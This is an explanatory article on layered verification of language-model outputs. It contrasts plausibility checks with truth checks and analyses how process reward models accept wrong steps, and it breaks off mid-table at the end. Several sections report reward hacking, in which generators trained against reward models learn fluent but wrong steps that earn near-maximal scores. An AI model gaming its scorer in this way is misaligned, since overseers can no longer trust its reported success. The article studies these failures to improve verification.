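# Plausibility checks and truth checks in layered AI verification

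## What is the difference between checking plausibility and checking truth?

Language models make mistakes in the answers, proofs, programs and reports they write. Where an error could do serious harm, developers usually check a model's output before passing it to a user or another program. Some checks are ordinary software, such as a test suite that runs a program, and others are language models instructed to grade another model's output. Layered verification means running several checks in sequence so that later ones can catch errors that earlier ones missed.

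Some layers of AI verification check plausibility, while others check truth. A plausibility check depends on the output's fluency, form or internal consistency, so a well-made falsehood can pass it. A truth check depends on evidence that would differ if the claim were false, such as the result of running code, a measurement, a reference answer, or the output of a proof checker (a program that confirms each step of a formal proof). The two kinds of check are easy to confuse because they often agree, since careful work tends to be both well written and correct.

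### One answer through a pipeline

Suppose a hospital manager gives a model a briefing note and asks how many names the waiting list held at the end of the year. The note records 500 names in January, a rise of 20% by June and a fall of 20% by December. It adds that equal percentage changes cancel out. The generator, the model that produces the candidate answer, writes:

> The list began the year with 500 names. It grew by 20% in the first half and shrank by 20% in the second. Because equal percentage changes cancel, it ended the year at 500.

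The candidate goes first to a coherence gate. A gate is a layer that accepts or rejects, and only accepted candidates go on. This one is another language model, with instructions to reject any text whose steps contradict each other or do not connect. It finds no fault. The candidate is now a survivor, meaning that it has passed every earlier gate, and it reaches a correctness scorer. The scorer assigns a number between 0 and 1, and the pipeline releases any answer above a threshold, say 0.8. (Some scorers grade the complete answer; process reward models grade each step.)

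The answer is wrong. The list grew by a fifth of 500, or 100, to reach 600 in June, then shrank by a fifth of 600, or 120, to end at 480. A scorer that does the multiplication will reject the answer, but one that estimates from the text alone how much it resembles good answers may well give it 0.9.

The candidate has three qualities that do not depend on its being correct. It is fluent, which *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a method for grading generated text, defines as grammatical, natural and easy to understand. It is internally consistent, meaning that no statement contradicts another and each step has what it needs from the steps before. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example of an inconsistent solution, which adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step produced a 42. The waiting-list answer has no such gap, since its conclusion follows from the rule about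 equal changes. It is also faithful, meaning that it agrees with the source it was given, since both the figures and the rule come from the note. But the answer is incorrect because the rule is false, and nothing in the wording, the structure or the note shows this.

Lee and Hockenmaier note that some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. Here it always means agreement with a supplied source, even if the source is wrong.

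### The four combinations

Plausibility and truth vary separately, and the waiting-list question can produce every combination of them.

| Candidate | Example | Plausibility check | Truth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and true | "The list grew to 600 names, then fell by 120 to 480." | Accepts | Accepts |
| Plausible and false | "The two changes cancel, so the list ended at 500." | Accepts, wrongly | Rejects |
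| Implausible and true | "480 names end. Is times 0.96." | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts |
| Implausible and false | "It shrank, so it grew to minus 40 names." | Rejects | Rejects |

Even when it works as designed, a plausibility check accepts false claims that sound plausible and rejects true claims that sound implausible. It gives the same result as a truth check on plausible true claims and implausible false ones, so the choice of test cases matters a good deal. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) remark in *The Future of Facts* that a verifier can reject "The capital of France is Banana" much more easily than "The capital of France is London." Rejecting the first sentence requires no knowledge of geography. A developer who tests a verifier only on absurd wrong answers will learn very little about how it handles plausible ones.

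Truth checks also make errors, but for different reasons. An answer key can contain a wrong entry, and a test suite can omit the one input on which a program fails. A program that compares answers can miss a correct one in an unusual format. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk in *Variation in Verification* by adding a model judge to their automatic matcher. A truth check also tests only the claim its evidence bears on. If the generator had reached 480 through two mistakes that offset each other, an answer key would have confirmed the number without testing the reasoning.

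### What moves the verdict

Whether a check measures plausibility or truth depends on which evidence changes its verdict, not on its name, which only reflects what its developers wanted it to measure. Developers can test this by changing the facts while keeping the prose equally polished, then changing the polish while keeping the facts.

Some labels accurately describe what a judge checks. The fluency judge in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) is designed to check only plausibility. Its instructions say not to penalise false claims, because a factually wrong sentence can still read smoothly. Other labels can be misleading, such as "correctness" in *OpeNLGauge*, which means the absence of incorrect statements with respect to the input and is close to what this account calls faithfulness. Model judges can also confuse criteria that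 their instructions separate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that they often conflate fluency with relevance.

A language model asked "is this correct?" may answer from plausibility, even though the question calls for a truth check. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured this in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, using 1,280 syllogisms, arguments of two premises and a conclusion. They asked ten open models whether each argument was valid, that is, whether the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether it is believable. Half the arguments had conclusions that were true in the real world (their definition of "plausible"), and half had false ones. One valid argument has a false conclusion: all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats. One invalid argument has a true conclusion: no dogs are cats; no canines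 are cats; so some dogs are canines.

When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered without writing out any reasoning, it wrongly accepted about 2% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions, but 32.5% of those with true, believable ones. It also recognised every valid argument with a believable conclusion, but only 61% of those with an unbelievable one. The internal activity of the models tested had one direction that separated "true" from "false" statements and another, close to it, that separated "valid" from "invalid" arguments. Adding the truth direction during processing could flip a model's verdict on validity. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between scores, because altering plausibility inside the model changed its answer to a question about logic.

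The effect can shrink when a model reasons step by step before answering. When Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the same models with and without this reasoning, the average accuracy advantage on cases where belief and logic agree fell from 35 percentage points to about 10. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21 points to 1. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also found a significant belief bias in most of the models it tested. Psychologists described the same bias in people in 1983.

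Plausibility and truth also differ in law, where more is at stake than in syllogisms. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored answers for relevance to the question and for correctness. Every model gave highly relevant answers, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated across individual answers (0.08). The study advises against using relevance or coherence scores as gates in high-stakes legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how researchers had models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners gave the model-written judgments excellent marks for style and language. At first glance the judgments looked formally correct even to the jury, but none was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions.

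### Accept rates and precision

A gate's true-accept rate (TAR) is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and its false-accept rate (FAR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. To judge how far to trust an accepted answer, a user needs the gate's precision, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Precision depends on both rates and on what share of the candidates reaching the gate are correct.

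Let p be the share of arriving candidates that are correct. Of all candidates, a fraction p·TAR are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)·FAR are wrong and pass. Dividing the correct ones that pass by everything that passes gives:

precision = p·TAR / (p·TAR + (1 − p)·FAR)

Suppose a gate with a TAR of 0.9 and a FAR of 0.3 checks 1,000 candidates, half of them correct. It accepts 450 of the 500 correct candidates and 150 of the 500 wrong ones. Of the 600 accepted, 450 are correct, so precision is 75% and one accepted answer in four is wrong.

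The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The gate multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by TAR/FAR, here 3, which turns even odds into three to one. If the two rates are equal, the gate discards candidates without improving the precision of those that remain. If FAR is higher, accepted answers are less likely to be correct than unfiltered ones. Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are correct before filtering. The same gate yields a precision of 43% when that share is 20%, and 96% when it is 90%.

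Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between precision and the generator's own accuracy "verifier gain". In the example it is 25 percentage points. Resampling, where the generator keeps trying until the gate accepts something, can improve a pipeline's accuracy by at most this amount. A gate can have high accuracy even when it provides no gain. For example, when 90% of candidates are correct, a gate that accepts everything gives the right verdict 90% of the time without improving the output.

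Real verifiers can come close to that. For the benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps from model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, and 58% of the steps were correct. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's summary scores as a verifier imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. With those rates, the formula gives a precision of roughly 60%, up from 58%.

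The rates also depend on the problems and the generator. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. They found that the true acceptance rate (TAR) rose as problems became easier, while the false acceptance rate (FAR) rose as the generator became stronger, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. A developer who replaces the generator therefore has to measure the verifier's rates again.

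### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the confidence in model-based checking rests on the idea that verifying an answer is easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, trace this idea to computational complexity theory, which studies a large class of problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to confirm. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to deduction, where a solver has to find all the steps from premises to conclusion but a checker only has to confirm that each step is valid. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave the same principle as one of his reasons for optimism about making AI systems safe in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

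The principle that checking is easier than producing has exceptions. Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. An answer key or a good set of tests makes checking easier because someone has already done the hard part. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, also treats checking as easier only under some conditions. Some false claims are easy to reject because they break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited document, but rejecting others takes the same expertise as answering the question correctly.

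Evidence is mixed on whether language models are better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* trained open models on invented facts and found that they could recognise a fact before they could produce it. But after training on a changed version of a fact, the models often accepted both the old answer and the new one. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), compared verifying with solving on multiple-choice reasoning, program writing and multi-step problems. Models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small local errors in solutions that were nearly right. Explicit grading criteria improved their accuracy.

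*Hard2Verify* seems to contradict this. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded their own proofs, and on most problems they graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a weak test, however, because a verifier that accepted every step would already match the share written correctly. Exceeding that share shows some ability to spot errors, but not how much.

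The complexity argument shows that a quick checking procedure exists, but a model asked for a verdict may not carry it out. Stechly and colleagues compared GPT-4's own checking with a program's on tasks that included arithmetic puzzles and graph colouring (giving each point on a diagram a colour so that no two connected points match). When GPT-4 criticised its own answers, results got worse in most of the tasks, largely because it rejected valid solutions. When a short program checked the answers, by working out the sum or comparing the colours at both ends of every line, results improved substantially. Most of that improvement remained even when the researchers removed all feedback and repeated the same question to GPT-4 until the program accepted an answer.

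## Do process reward models reward correct reasoning or plausible reasoning?

In practice, process reward models (PRMs), which grade each step of a solution, reward a mixture of correctness and plausibility. Developers intend them as truth checks and train them on labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect. However, a typical PRM scores a new solution using only the problem and the written steps, with no answer key or measurement that could contradict a false claim. PRMs catch many real errors, but several widely used ones accept most of the wrong steps in a standard test. This weakness matters most when a search or training run maximizes their scores.

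### From grading answers to grading steps

PRMs grew out of models that graded whole solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 8,500 grade-school math problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) and had a generator write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest, a method known as best-of-N. With enough training data, this helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. A model that scores complete solutions in this way is called an outcome reward model.

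There were early signs that the verifier used shortcuts. Accuracy rose as the generator produced more solutions per problem, up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger generator, which suggested to them that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics".

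Outcome labels also mark a solution as correct when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer, and they don't show where an incorrect solution goes wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, therefore paid people to grade individual steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM selected one with the correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

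### How developers build a PRM

A developer splits solutions into steps, typically at line breaks, and then needs a label for each step. PRM800K's labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that made no progress. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. In most of the dataset, they stopped at the first negative step.

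Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how the Qwen team at Alibaba did this with eight attempts per step. A "hard" label counts the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right final answer. A "soft" label is the share of attempts that do.

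Both labels measure a solution's prospects of reaching the right answer, which can differ from the correctness of the latest step. In the waiting-list answer from the previous section, the false step was that equal percentage changes cancel. If one of eight continuations ignored that step and did the multiplication, it would reach the right answer, 480, and the false step would get a hard label of "correct". On a difficult problem, a correct step can get a label of "wrong" because all eight continuations fail later.

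Training usually minimises the total cross-entropy loss over all labelled steps. If the PRM gives a step the score s, the loss is −log s when the label is "correct" and −log(1 − s) when it is "wrong". A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a step labelled "correct" and 2.30 on one labelled "wrong", so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

To compare whole solutions, the developer also has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a solution has ten steps, nine with a score of 0.95 and one with 0.3. The product is 0.19 and the minimum is 0.3, but the mean is 0.89, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. An average can therefore hide a fatal error in a long solution. The product, however, penalises length, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 while five give 0.77. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the product (78.2%) and the minimum (77.6%).

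The best way to combine step scores into one score for a solution depends on what the step scores mean. A PRM trained on sampled continuations estimates, at each step, the chance that the solution will reach a correct answer. Multiplying those estimates counts nearly the same forecast repeatedly, and Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better for these models. The product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgments of each step.

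The same question arises during training when the only labels are final answers. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging gives every step equal credit whether or not it caused the failure, even though a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. But when they trained a model using only the worst step in each solution, the model soon gave meaningful predictions only at the end of each solution, like an outcome reward model. They settled on a weighted average that gives the most weight to the steps most likely to be wrong.

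### What the labels teach

Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of labels on *ProcessBench*, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on faultless ones. A PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, one trained on a language model's judgments scored 46.5, and one trained on sampled continuations scored 40.1. The human dataset was less than a third the size of either of the others.

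The ranking changed when the same PRMs each chose the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on sampled continuations came first, with 65.9% correct answers, and the one trained on human labels came last, with 64.9%. All of them did slightly worse than a majority vote, which got 66.2%. This best-of-N test counts only whether the chosen solution's final answer is correct, so a PRM is not penalized for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step. A stricter PRM may do worse on the test because it gives such solutions lower scores.

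Several public PRMs appear to have drifted towards grading the answer. Four of those that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. To correct this, the team kept only the training examples, roughly 40% of the data, on which the sampled labels and a model judge agreed about where the error was. The resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the Qwen PRM was still the strongest overall in its comparison on that test, and credited this to large-scale step labels.

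### Where the pull towards plausibility comes from

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace the problem partly to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. One wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, so a solution that fails at step eight, for example, counts as wrong but contributes seven correct steps and only one wrong one.

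The 14.2% understates the generator's natural success rate, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately gave their labellers wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM rated highly. They expected the PRM to learn most from these. Only 13.2% of solutions in the main phase of labelling reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in a small early phase in which labellers chose among alternative steps. The surplus of correct steps matters more for training, since a PRM learns from steps.

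This surplus can make a PRM lenient. Suppose that the PRM cannot distinguish correct steps of a certain kind from wrong ones, and that a share c of these steps are correct. If it gives them all the score s, its average loss is −c·log s − (1 − c)·log(1 − s), which is smallest when s equals c. If c is 0.73, the best score is 0.73, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts every such step. The wrong steps that are accepted are the plausible ones, which the PRM cannot distinguish from correct work. Lightman and colleagues noticed slight leniency in their own PRM. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if its probability of being negative exceeded 20%.

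PRM800K cannot be the whole explanation, because the Qwen team built the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from sampled continuations. However, the team discarded everything after the first wrong step, so each faulty solution supplied at most one negative example, as in PRM800K. The hard labels also favor positive examples, because a step counts as "correct" if just one of eight continuations reaches the right answer.

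One error that fooled the PRM of Lightman and colleagues was a plausible but wrong counting step. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution correctly counted 30 possible outcomes, but it counted only five ways to exchange the same colour, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour he received, and returning either one works, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The faulty step looks like a sound counting argument, and the error can be found only by redoing the count.

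### How often wrong steps pass

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, measured this more systematically. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular kinds of error, which gave 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly classified 95.36% of the correct steps but only 30.66% of the wrong ones. The table gives their results as accept rates, and its last column is the odds multiplier from the previous section, TAR/FAR.

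| Model | Correct steps accepted (TAR) | Wrong steps accepted (FAR) | TAR/FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |

GenPRM-7B errs in the other direction, rejecting about three-quarters of the wrong steps but also nearly half of the correct ones. Its acceptance of a step is therefore better evidence that the step is correct than the Qwen model's, though GenPRM has the lowest overall benchmark score of the five. Its false rejections add up over a long solution. If errors on different steps were independent, GenPRM would accept every step of a correct ten-step solution about 0.15% of the time, compared with about 62% for the Qwen model.

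A verifier's strictness can be partly adjusted after training. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) changed the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a general model, while it checked steps. In one case, the unmodified model repeated a solution's faulty algebra and approved it. When pushed towards strictness, the model did the expansion itself, found a coefficient of 197 where the solution had 152, and rejected the step. Pushing the model towards leniency corrected a different mistake, in which it had rejected a sound step for using a decimal approximation.

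The false-accept rates on PRMBench probably overstate how often PRMs accept false statements, because the benchmark also counts redundant and circular steps as errors, even though a redundant step can be true. The Qwen PRM scored 49.0 on redundancy, where people scored 80.2, and 71.8 on statements that contradict established facts, where people scored 84.8. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's errors, so they may also differ from those a generator makes by itself.

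Naturally occurring errors are hard for PRMs too. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the *ProcessBench* solutions that reach a correct answer through a wrong step, where the right answer makes the bad reasoning look more plausible. On average across four levels of difficulty, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found the error in 53.9% of these solutions, and no PRM from another developer did so in more than 28%.

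A step's score can also change when its correctness does not. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public scorers on 4,687 chains of reasoning, using edits that should not change a step's label. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to a step's position, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM to inflating the number of steps. By the test suggested in the previous section, which changes the presentation while holding the facts fixed, all of these scores depend partly on presentation.

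### What selection does to an imperfect scorer

A lenient scorer limits how much a system gains from generating more solutions. Suppose a generator writes N independent solutions to a problem, a share p of them are correct, and the system returns a random solution from those the scorer accepts. Agrawal and colleagues derive the accuracy of this procedure in three steps.

1. A random solution passes with probability q = p·TAR + (1 − p)·FAR.
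2. At least one of the N solutions passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.
3. The returned solution is then correct with probability p·TAR/q, which is the scorer's precision.

Ignoring the case in which nothing passes, accuracy is the product of the last two quantities. As N grows, (1 − q)^N shrinks to zero and accuracy settles at the precision. If the scorer accepts every correct solution, so that TAR is 1, the limit is:

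p / (p + (1 − p)·FAR)

With a FAR of 0.1 and p = 0.3, the limit is 81%. On a harder problem with p = 0.01, the same scorer has a limit of 9%, because wrong solutions outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1 and a tenth of them pass. No amount of extra sampling helps. Reaching even odds at p = 0.01 would require a FAR of about 1%. (These rates apply to whole solutions, so the step-level rates from PRMBench cannot go straight into the formula.)

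When there are no false accepts, false rejections slow a search but don't lower its limit. If FAR is zero, every solution that passes is correct, so the limit is 100% for any TAR above zero. With p = 0.3, a search takes 9 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding a correct solution if the scorer accepts every correct one, and 19 if it accepts half of them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on false accepts, because these cap a search's success, while false rejections slow it.

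The general limit is the scorer's precision, which also depends on TAR, so the conclusion above is too simple for a scorer that makes both kinds of error. When FAR is above zero, false rejections lower the limit too. With p = 0.3 and FAR = 0.1, reducing TAR from 1 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 81% to 68%. Making a PRM stricter raises the limit only if it reduces FAR by a larger proportion than TAR.

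The formula also assumes a scorer that only accepts or rejects, in which case accuracy rises to a plateau. Real systems usually return the solution with the highest score. If a few wrong solutions score higher than any correct one, more sampling makes it more likely that one of them is sampled and returned. This would explain why accuracy fell after 400 solutions in the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues saw a slight decline in their outcome model on the easiest problems, but their PRM did not decline over the same samples.

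Some systems apply the PRM while the generator is still writing. In guided beam search, the generator proposes several next steps, the PRM scores the partial solutions, and the system continues only those with the highest scores. One high score for a wrong step can remove the correct branches from the search before any of them reaches an answer.

### What reinforcement learning does to it

Reinforcement learning goes further than selection and changes the generator itself. The generator writes solutions, the PRM scores them, and training makes high-scoring steps more likely. To keep the model from changing too much, developers commonly subtract a penalty for departing from the original, or reference, model. If π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of writing step y, r(y) is the reward for that step and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is:

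π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward is in the exponent, a score that is slightly too high can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model multiplies out the waiting-list percentages 99% of the time and writes the false rule about cancelling changes 1% of the time, and the PRM scores the multiplication 0.6 and the more elegant false rule 0.9. With β = 0.1, the odds of the false rule against the multiplication increase by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability rises from 1% to 17%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 80%. If the two scores were swapped, the false rule would almost disappear.

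In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning in general. When two actions are worth almost the same, a tiny error in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to the other. Adding a bonus for randomness removes these jumps, so small reward errors change behaviour only slightly, but the resulting policy is more random and no longer maximises the reward. The parameter β involves a similar trade-off, since a larger value limits both the damage from a step scored too highly and what the model can learn from correctly scored steps.

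Experiments suggest that models do learn to produce steps that PRMs score too highly. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models against PRMs on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The models earned rewards above 0.9, close to the maximum, while fewer than 4% of their answers were correct. The study describes current PRMs as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers" and attributes 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

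That description goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In the same study, simple style changes shifted the scores by less than 0.1, and the PRMs did detect some corrupted reasoning, though different models missed different kinds. A pure fluency detector would have responded more to style and less to logic. But PRMs that withstand ordinary rewording can still fail when used to train a generator, because training favours whatever wording they score too highly. The standard tests would not reveal this. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that those tests measure how well a PRM locates errors and ranks existing solutions, and leave out solutions that a generator has optimised against its score.

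### Training a PRM to compare steps

The formula for the best policy also suggests a remedy. The relative probability of a correct and a wrong step depends on the difference between their rewards, so a PRM that always ranks the correct step higher will push the generator the right way, whatever the absolute scores. Agrawal and colleagues built a training method called PRISM on this idea. It takes a correct and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution and minimises:

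loss = −log σ(r_correct − r_wrong)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is largest when the wrong step scores higher than the correct one, and it falls as the correct step's score rises relative to the wrong one's. Suppose a PRM gives 0.85 to a correct step and 0.80 to one that is identical except for an arithmetic error at the end. Cross-entropy penalizes the 0.80 heavily and pushes it towards zero, which may also lower the scores of sound reasoning that resembles the incorrect step. The contrastive loss only widens the gap between the two scores.

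The method needs wrong steps that are hard to dismiss. Agrawal and colleagues got about 26,000 pairs by matching the existing labels in PRM800K. They increased the total to about 220,000, without any new human labels, by taking later steps from the same solution and using them as wrong continuations of an earlier point. In a correct waiting-list solution, for example, "it ended the year at 480" would be a wrong continuation right after "the list began with 500 names", because nothing yet supports it. They then trained the model on easy pairs before harder ones and left out any pair that it still ranked the wrong way round.

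PRISM cut Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's false-accept rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised its false-reject rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. The ratio of the true-accept rate to the false-accept rate rose from 1.4 to 1.9, so the model became more discriminating as well as stricter. Training on the augmented data with the ordinary loss left the false-accept rate at 67%, which shows that the form of the loss mattered. The PRISM-trained model also chose better solutions in best-of-N and guided search, on both mathematics and programming problems.

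It is less clear that PRISM made the PRM better at recognising falsehood. The later steps it uses as wrong examples are often true statements in the wrong place, so they teach the model to judge coherence, meaning whether a step follows from what is already written. The detailed results fit this reading. By the last round of training, the score for detecting circular reasoning had risen from 55.0 to 66.0 and the score for missing prerequisites from 57.7 to 62.4, while the average over the four categories that cover false and contradictory statements was 71.0 before and after.

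Results elsewhere are mixed. On the olympiad problems in *ProcessBench*, the PRM located the first error in 58.5% of faulty solutions by the third round, up from 54.6%, but it recognised only 72.6% of faultless ones, down from 85.5%. F1 fell slightly on three of the four sets of problems. Agrawal and colleagues also used PRISM as the reward for training a small model, which then solved 42.5% of grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% when trained on the original PRM. Its accuracy was slightly lower with PRISM on two harder sets and zero with either reward on AIME.

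PRMBench may also overstate PRISM's performance, because its solutions and PRISM's training pairs both come from PRM800K. For this reason, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on that dataset from its own PRMBench comparison. Even on these favourable figures, PRISM accepts almost half of the wrong steps. Because the contrastive loss does not depend on absolute scores, a pipeline that accepts everything above a fixed threshold needs a new threshold after retraining.

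### Process rewards and outcome rewards compared

Since PRMs are so easy to exploit, a developer might prefer to reward only correct final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a reward based on an answer key is hard to cheat, but it gives one number for a whole solution and does not show which steps helped. The paper also notes that a PRM gives feedback at every step, but its scores are predictions and can be wrong.

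Process and outcome reward models can be nearly equal at choosing among finished solutions but differ widely at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM and an outcome reward model, each with 72 billion parameters. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM averaged 69.3% and the outcome model 68.9%. On *ProcessBench*, which tests error location, the PRM scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9.

In training, better answers do not guarantee better reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school problems with different mixtures of rewards. The process reward came from a program rather than a learned PRM. The program compared each calculation with those in a reference solution, which makes the reward closer to a truth check. Training on this reward alone gave 63.7% correct answers, compared with 53.8% for training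 on final answers alone.

The written reasoning, by contrast, got worse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the model before training. The paper's abstract nevertheless credits process rewards with more valid steps. The process-trained model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, perhaps because each matching calculation earned a reward regardless of how the steps fitted together. A mixture of 90% process and 10% outcome reward did better, with 61.1% correct answers and 60% well-formed solutions. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that rewarding correct steps can leave the whole argument unchecked.

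*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V and Gandhudi, 2026) found a different limit in outcome rewards. Models had to apply access rules and cite the reasons for each decision, and a program could grade this reasoning exactly by listing every minimal set of facts that justified the decision. The researchers trained models against seven deliberately weakened versions of this checker while the exact version scored every answer. Rewards from checkers that looked only at the final decision soon reached their maximum, and the model learned nothing more from them. An audit before training, plus a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure a checker would produce.

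How much an answer-only reward misses depends on how often correct answers come from bad reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that this was extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They argue that a mathematical problem has so many possible answers that a faulty argument will seldom reach the right one. Verdicts that choose between two options are easier to guess, and in their tests correct verdicts often came with flawed reasons. If the MATH-500 result holds generally, an answer key is a good check on mathematical reasoning as well as on the result, and a PRM adds little where a key exists.

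*ProcessBench* (2024) is less reassuring. Its annotators found wrong steps in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to MATH problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to two sets of olympiad-level problems. Part of the difference may come from the generators, since the *ProcessBench* solutions date from 2024 or earlier and newer models may make fewer such errors. Part may also come from the grading. People checked the *ProcessBench* solutions, while Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference, and a model judge may miss some of the plausible errors that people mark. Even so, the share of flawed solutions in *ProcessBench* rises with difficulty, and MATH-500 contains none of the olympiad-level sets on which it found the most faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

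## Why are the errors that pass a plausibility filter harder to catch?

A plausibility filter removes the errors that are easiest to see, so the ones that get through tend to be harder for the next check to catch too. In the waiting-list example, a coherence gate rejects "It shrank, so it grew to minus 40 names" and passes "The two changes cancel, so the list ended at 500." A correctness scorer placed after the gate therefore receives few errors of the first kind and many of the second. Because of this selection effect, a false-accept rate measured on unfiltered answers is too low for the answers the scorer now receives.

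### A thousand candidates

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 500 are correct, 350 contain clumsy errors and 150 contain polished errors. A coherence gate checks them first, and a correctness scorer then checks those that pass.

| Candidates | Number | Gate passes | Survivors | Scorer accepts | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
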